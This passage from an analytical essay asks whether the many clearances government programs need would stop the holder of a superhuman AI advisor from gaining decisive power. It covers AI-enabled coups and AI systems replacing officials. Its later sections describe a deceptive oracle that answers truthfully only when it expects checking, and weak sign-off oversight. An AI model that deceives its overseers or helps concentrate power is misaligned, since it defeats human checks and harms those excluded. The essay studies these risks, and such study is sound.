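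For a ten-year plan, the two sides may differ less than they seem to. The plan would span at least two American presidential elections. Even an advisor that forecast the later one better than any human team might put one party's chance at only 55 percent, so the plan would have to work under either party. Amodei, who expects far more from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do, also thinks that even a very powerful system could see only slightly further ahead in a chaotic process. Smaller forecasts, such as whether a certain office will object to a clause, may have more room to improve, because agencies keep records of past objections and few people have tried hard to predict the next one. These forecasts would help with a fixed plan, but they seem more useful for a plan that officials revise, because the officials need to look only one or two steps ahead.

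### Whether institutions set the pace

Narayanan and Kapoor's larger claim is that institutions limit how quickly AI can change society. According to the *Guide*, they argue that people benefit from AI only once they deploy it, and that many of the obstacles to deployment lie outside the technology. A company has to turn an AI model into a product, and users have to learn to use it. Organizations and laws may then have to change too, which often takes collective action and is the least predictable part. Their example is air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the consequences of failing to modernize it have become obvious. In slides for a talk, Narayanan compares AI adoption with the electrification of factories, which also required changes to organizations and business models.

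They stress that their argument does not assume AI will stop improving, so neither a disappointing new model nor an impressive one should change anyone's mind about it. Evidence about deployment is more relevant. The small rise in software releases fits their view well. The company that He and colleagues studied fits it less well, since it reorganized its code review within ten months. But that company was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what its developers could spend on the tools, and the researchers regard their results as closer to an upper bound than to an average.

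*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts several of these points, including that new technology spreads slowly where safety is critical. It objects that Narayanan and Kapoor understate the effects of AI, which might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. The objection mainly concerns how large the change will eventually be, so someone could accept it and still expect a port authority to take two years over a contract.

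Amodei asks how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He lists five things that can limit the value of intelligence:

- the speed of the outside world, including the time it takes to communicate with people
- a lack of data
- complexity that makes some things unpredictable
- constraints from humans, such as laws, habits and the behavior of governments
- the laws of physics

He expects these limits to hold AI back a great deal at first and less over time, because it can find ways around many of them. For example, it might improve the clinical trial system or help create places where trials involve less bureaucracy.

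Amodei is less confident about economic policy than about medicine. He does not think governments will or should hand their economic policy over to an AI system, but he finds it plausible that "AI finance ministers and central bankers" could match the 10 percent annual growth that several East Asian countries once achieved. He believes human planners there succeeded by using a few key policy levers, without trying to control the whole economy. Good advice should matter most for this kind of policy, because a few people can carry out much of it. However, the AI he describes does more than advise. It can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions, and he expects it to speed up progress especially if it isn't limited to analysis.

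Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) gives more weight than Amodei does to human imperfections and to existing institutions and laws. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* thinks Amodei gives such limits too much weight. AI could apply many times more intellectual work to a problem than civilization has ever applied to one, so the commenter doubts anyone can be confident that most of the bottlenecks Amodei describes can't be sped up or avoided.

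The commenter's argument is persuasive for bottlenecks that exist because nobody has found a better method, such as slow experiments on animals. It is weaker for a clearance, where the obstacle may be a person who knows the alternatives and prefers to refuse. But people can change the rules that make the clearance necessary. Congress passed the permitting law nine weeks after senators introduced it, though the debate behind it had gone on for years. An advisor could help draft such reforms and find terms that both parties would accept.

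Reform may still come too late to help the plan that prompted it. Suppose an agency has six years of work left after instant drafting, and a reform takes two years to pass and then halves the time still needed. The agency would finish in four years instead of six. If the reform has an even chance of passing, it saves one year on average. Plans that start after the reform would get the full benefit, taking three years instead of six.

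## Whether joint action limits the power of whoever holds the advisor

A government that finishes its programs in three years instead of six serves its citizens well, but this does not give it control of the world. Some writers on AI think that the first holder of a superhuman system might be able to gain such control. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) calls the lead needed to do this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technology and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination".

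Bostrom calls an AI system that only answers questions an "oracle". He thinks an oracle would probably be easier to control than a system that acts. But he warns that even an oracle that works exactly as intended "could give a decisive strategic advantage to its operator", who might have no legitimate claim to such power and might not use it for the common good.

Bostrom's reason is that a system that answers questions makes much the same things possible as one that carries out commands. An oracle could write step-by-step instructions for anything the command-executing system would do, and he expects people who follow them to lose relatively little speed or convenience. That may be true when one person follows the instructions. In Oakland they would have gone to EDA, the Port, an airline and HEW, and the work would have been delayed by years.

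The argument that joint action would prevent a decisive strategic advantage has four premises.

1. To turn advice into power over rivals, the holder must carry out large government programs.
2. Such programs need many clearances.
3. Advice cannot secure all of those clearances.
4. While the holder is collecting them, rivals have time to respond.

Some international relations scholars hold a similar view. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, mention sceptics who point out that brilliant ideas still have to get through procurement and production. But those sceptics were explaining why AI might not speed up economic growth much. Their argument may not apply as well to domination, which might need only one project to succeed, while growth needs thousands.

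The third premise is easy to accept, but it supports less than it seems to. In the earlier example, the plan still had nearly a one-in-three chance of success despite the five clearances that advice could not affect. If the plan were for world domination, those odds would not reassure the rivals.

### Advice that few people have to approve

The premise that power requires large programs is weaker. Bostrom writes that by the early 1970s cryptographers in the British government knew two of the most important ideas in public-key cryptography, which academics discovered only in 1976 and 1978. Using the ideas required no port or factory, and a handful of people could keep them secret. Advice about the weak points in a rival's computer networks might be just as easy to use. If an intelligence agency already had the budget and legal authority to act on it, and needed three clearances that were each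 95 percent likely, the plan would have an 86 percent chance of going ahead.

However, Britain's head start in cryptography did not make it dominant, and most secrets of this kind are useful but not decisive. Under the much harder test in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a superintelligent system would give one state a decisive military advantage only if it undermined a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation.

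Rendall and colleagues describe two ways analysts fear this could happen. A state might find and destroy an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or it might build a missile defense that lets nothing through. The missile defense would need factories, bases, tests and years of appropriations, so joint action would be a serious obstacle. Finding submarines might take only better analysis of data a navy already collects. Destroying them all at once would still take many ships and crews, though a navy can order its crews to take part.

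The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, shows that a large program may need approval from only a few people. It employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but most of them built or ran the facilities, and the army did not have to negotiate the bomb's design with each of them. According to Bostrom, getting the project started was harder. The physicist Leó Szilárd persuaded Eugene Wigner to persuade Albert Einstein to sign a letter meant to convince President Roosevelt, who remained skeptical even after the work had reached full scale. Secrecy and war then kept out most of the people who might have objected. A program's size is therefore a poor guide to how many people can stop it, probably most of all for military programs.

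The most worrying case is advice about building another AI system. Bostrom points out that an oracle could write the source code for a system that carries out commands. The holder would then need engineers and computers, but not an agency's consent for anything the second system could do by itself.

### What a delay does to a lead

*The Manhattan Trap* says that "Advantage is necessarily relative", and a rival is also slowed by its own legislature, contractors and port authorities. Suppose one country gets an advisor two years before another, and each then needs five years to turn the advice into a working weapon. The first country still finishes two years ahead, so the delay has postponed the danger without reducing it.

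A delay shrinks the lead only if the follower can do the work faster than the leader. If spying let the second country finish its weapon in two and a half years, it would be ready six months before the first.

History suggests that followers can often do this. Bostrom looks at six technologies that mattered to the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The follower was about 49 months behind with the fission bomb, 36 with the fusion bomb, and 60 with missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. With satellites, human spaceflight and intercontinental missiles, the gap was four months or less. Many of the followers benefited from espionage or published information. Approving the last plan for the broadband grants took 57 months, longer than five of those six leads lasted.

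A lead in AI could be different, because it may grow as the system helps to improve itself. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a project takes nine months to go from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would reach strong superintelligence three months before its rival's system drove most of its own improvement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has argued for winning such a race, finds it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", as quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

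A lead of a few months might be decisive for a system that can act. An advisor has to work through a government, and NTIA expects to spend about three months reviewing its next round of broadband plans. People who disagree about whether a lead of months could be decisive may therefore be picturing different systems. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define artificial general intelligence as systems that can act on their own over long periods. They reconstruct the usual case for a decisive advantage, which is that such systems would automate most labor, speed up technological progress and so produce military superiority. An advisor automates only the thinking part of that labor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that even the winner of a race to build the more capable systems could completely dominate the losers.

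Friction can also produce a one-sided result by chance. Suppose that two countries each have an advisor and a 50 percent chance of completing the same decisive program. The chance that the first succeeds and the second fails is 25 percent. This falls to 5 percent if each country has a 95 percent chance of completing the program, because both will probably succeed, and to 3 percent if each has a 3 percent chance, because both will probably fail. Moderate friction is therefore more dangerous in this respect than very little or a great deal. Having more rivals reduces the danger. If the first country has four rivals and all five countries have a 50 percent chance, the chance that only the first succeeds is 3 percent.

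Rivals can also use the time to prepare countermeasures. Rendall and colleagues report James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart attempts to neutralize a nuclear deterrent, and that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome them. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) considers the more alarming possibility that leaders who expect another state to gain a monopoly on strategic power will take preventive action before it does.

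A program that needs many public approvals gives rivals plenty of warning, because legislators debate it, newspapers report its sites, and contractors advertise for staff. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race, and think it especially plausible if a country cannot credibly promise not to use its advantage. The fourth premise may therefore be correct but not very reassuring, because rivals could respond by attacking.

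### Twenty plans and one treasury

The holder of a superhuman advisor could try many plans. If twenty plans each had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Governments without such an advisor also try many things at once, but the advisor could supply far more plans worth trying, and the holder might need only one to work.

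But plans carried out by the same government are rarely independent, because they need money from the same treasury and often votes from the same legislature. In the next table, each of the twenty plans always has a 5 percent overall chance of success, but all of them depend on one shared clearance.

| Chance of the shared clearance | Chance of each plan after that | At least one of the twenty succeeds |
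|---|---|---|
| No shared clearance | 5% | 64% |
| 50% | 10% | 44% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% |
| 10% | 50% | 10% |

In the bottom row, the twenty plans together are only about twice as likely to produce a success as a single plan. Adding another hundred would make almost no difference, because the chance of any success can't exceed the chance of getting the shared clearance. The holder should put nearly all its effort into the legislature, or look for a plan that doesn't need it.

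The legislature might also change its mind. If it reconsiders the whole set each year, with an independent 20 percent chance of agreeing, it has a 67 percent chance of agreeing at least once in five years. But by the end of those five years, a rival two years behind would have had its own advisor for three.

A shared treasury limits how many plans the government can try, as well as each plan's chance of success. If the government can afford only three of the twenty, and their outcomes are independent, the chance of at least one success is 14 percent. It could do better if plans failed early and at little cost, because it could then spend the remaining money on the next plan.

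The 64 percent also includes successes that are not decisive, and most successful government programs do not let anyone dominate the world. If one successful plan in ten were decisive, each plan would have a 0.5 percent chance of decisive success, and twenty independent plans would produce one about 10 percent of the time. An advisor might choose better than that, since it would have some idea which plans could be decisive. The direction of these corrections is probably more reliable than their size, because nobody has data on plans of this kind.

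### The people inside the holder

"The holder" would usually be a large number of people. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been able to get, a decisive military advantage, but it did not use the weapons to rule the world. KatjaGrace (2014) remarks in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group discussion of Bostrom's book, that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group inside it would have found that hard.

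The United States did try cooperation. Under the Baruch plan of 1946, it would have given up its nuclear monopoly and placed the technology under an international agency. The permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have given up their vetoes over nuclear matters. Stalin saw that the other members could outvote him, and refused. The plan needed his clearance, which the United States did not get during its four years of nuclear superiority.

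Bostrom lists several things that might stop a human organization from using a decisive advantage, including the costs of doing so, uncertainty about the result and the difficulty of coordinating its own members. If sixty people in a group of a hundred seized power and excluded the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the remaining twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Anyone invited to join the sixty therefore has reason to fear being excluded later, and so to defend the existing rules.

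The need for clearances, the separate agreements a plan requires from the people involved, would protect rivals best against a plot by a few officials. It would protect them much less against a government whose citizens broadly supported its actions, since nobody would need to break the existing rules.

A private company would face an extra obstacle, because a government might well take over its advisor. Bostrom expects governments to nationalize any project on their territory that they think is close to superintelligence. In the reading-group discussion, Paul Christiano argues that an economically dominant firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated than to take over everyone else's. How much friction the advisor met after a government takeover would depend partly on which government held it.

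### A centralized and a divided government

Suppose an advisor tells two countries how to build a network of seabed sensors for tracking submarines. In one country power is divided, and the plan needs thirty clearances from the legislature, the finance ministry, the coastal provinces and several private firms. In the other, the leader can order twenty-two of these participants to take part, which leaves eight who can refuse, perhaps foreign suppliers and a few powerful people the leader can't risk offending. Each clearance has a 95 percent chance of being given.

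| Government | One attempt at each clearance | Up to two attempts | Average time, asking once a month until each agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 0.21 | 0.93 | 32 months |
| Centralized | 0.66 | 0.98 | 8 months |
| Centralized, with hidden failures | 0.34 | 0.50 | 8 months |

With one attempt, the centralized government is three times as likely to get its clearances as the divided one. With two attempts, most of this difference disappears, leaving mainly a lead of about two years. That lead could matter a great deal in a race, given how short some of the Cold War gaps were. A divided country could lose such a race even if it got an advisor first.

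A provincial office that cannot refuse an order may still neglect the work, or report that a sensor is working when it is not. The table's last row allows for this by assuming that each of the twenty-two participants has a 3 percent chance of failing in this way, and that nobody finds out in time to try again. The centralized government's chance of success then falls to 34 percent with one attempt and 50 percent with two. With two attempts, the divided government does better, because people who can refuse openly will tell it where the problems are.

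The comparison is a little unfair to the centralized government, because participants in a divided government can also agree to a program and then do poor work. If all thirty had the same 3 percent chance of a hidden failure, the divided government's chance of success with two attempts would fall from 93 to 37 percent, below the centralized government's 50 percent. So the result depends on whether people who freely agree to a program are more reliable than people who are ordered to carry it out. World Airways freely agreed to a hiring plan and later withdrew it, but it told EDA, so the failure was not hidden.

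An advisor might help a centralized government with this problem more than it would help a divided one. It could compare reports from different offices and notice figures that conflict. But it could not make officials report honestly, and officials who expect punishment for bad news have a strong reason to falsify their reports and keep the figures consistent.

### When AI systems replace the officials

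Joint action limits rulers' power only if they need other people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that this need has long been a check on anyone who wants to seize power, and that advanced AI could remove it. If AI systems can do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group that controls the systems may no longer need many people's cooperation.

Suppose that, in the multiplicative model, obedient AI systems replaced the people behind sixty of seventy clearances, leaving ten that each have a 95 percent chance of being granted. The chance of getting all seventy on one attempt would rise from 3 percent to 60 percent. Bostrom's problem of the hundred conspirators would also shrink if, as he thinks, an AI system acting as a single unified agent has no members who might turn on one another.

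Replacing the officials would itself be a government program, and many of the officials would have a say in it. HEW would not have signed a plan to abolish its own power of review just because EDA found the reviews slow. But a government could replace officials gradually, by leaving posts empty when people retire and giving their work to AI systems. Nobody would then have to approve the change as a whole. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a risk of this kind, in which competition leads people to rely more and more on AI systems that each do what their users want, until humans no longer control society's institutions.

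However, a system that issues permits, pays contractors or guards a building is acting rather than advising. Replacing officials with such systems therefore does not refute the argument from joint action, but limits it to governments that keep AI in an advisory role. A holder who found the clearances frustrating would have an obvious reason to let AI act directly, and could ask the advisor how to arrange it.

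The boundary is also hard to see from outside. A law may require a named official to approve each plan, but the official may approve whatever the advisor recommends without reading it. The AI system is then making the decisions, even though it has never taken an action and the government formally still has all seventy clearances.

### Sign-offs as a check on the advisor

The clearances that protect other countries from the holder may also protect the holder from the advisor. Bostrom warns that an operator who follows an oracle's plan could cause a disaster just as surely as if the AI had carried it out itself. The plan might meet the operator's stated goal in a way that nobody wanted, or the oracle might have shaped its answers to steer people toward a hidden aim.

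Checking the answers helps only with some questions. People can verify a mathematical proof even if they could never have found it, and Bostrom suggests testing a random sample when checking every answer is impractical. But a deceptive oracle could answer correctly whenever it expected people to be able to check, and mislead them the rest of the time. Officials cannot check the long-term results of a ten-year plan when they approve it, so such an oracle could mislead them about those results.

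*Superintelligence 15*, a guide to this part of Bostrom's book, explains a further difficulty for a single overseer. The future is too complicated to describe in a short conversation, so the AI system has to summarize it. If the system is wrong about what people value and has not detected the error, its summary may leave out the one detail that would have made them refuse.

Many participants with different concerns are more likely to find that detail, because each knows what to look for. Even if the summary did not mention the problem, the Port would check what it owed, and the airline would check what the contract let the government take back.

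Requiring several people to approve a plan also makes their approval stronger evidence that the plan is good. With the persuasive advisor in the earlier example, one official's approval raised the probability that a plan was good from 50 percent to only 53 percent. If ten officials judge the plan independently and all approve, the probability rises to 76 percent. But if each official approves nine good plans in ten, only 35 percent of good plans get all ten approvals on one attempt.

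If all ten officials ask the same advisor about the plan and accept its answer, the figure goes back to 53 percent. The government would still have to wait for ten signatures, but they would no longer act as a check.

Bostrom proposes using several oracles with slightly different code and information, and showing people an answer only when all of them agree. A question has many possible false answers, so oracles that cannot communicate should find it hard to coordinate on the same lie. He considers this a weak safeguard, and it is even weaker against unintentional errors. Separately written programs shared errors in Knight and Leveson's experiment, and AI systems that learned from much the same text could easily do so too.

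The most useful reviewers would therefore be people who know something the advisor did not tell them. An engineer can measure the berth where a ship is supposed to dock. A training office can call last year's trainees and ask whether they found work. Such checks are slow, and a government in a hurry will be tempted to skip them. Rendall and colleagues warn that people who fail to recognize AI's limitations may rely too heavily on its judgments, including in a crisis. Governments are also most willing to suspend ordinary reviews during a crisis.

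Competition adds to the temptation. *Superintelligence 15* notes that AI systems under close human supervision might be too slow to compete with more independent ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model an AI race as a game between two countries. Each country gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Racing earns a country more points whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back. The same reasoning could apply to sign-offs.

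Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture of the AI race because they think racing is much more dangerous than the numbers imply and that each country can influence whether the other races. If they are right, a country might keep its own reviews partly to make it easier for a rival to do the same. The rival would have to be able to tell that the reviews were real, though, and it couldn't tell from a signature whether the official had read the plan.
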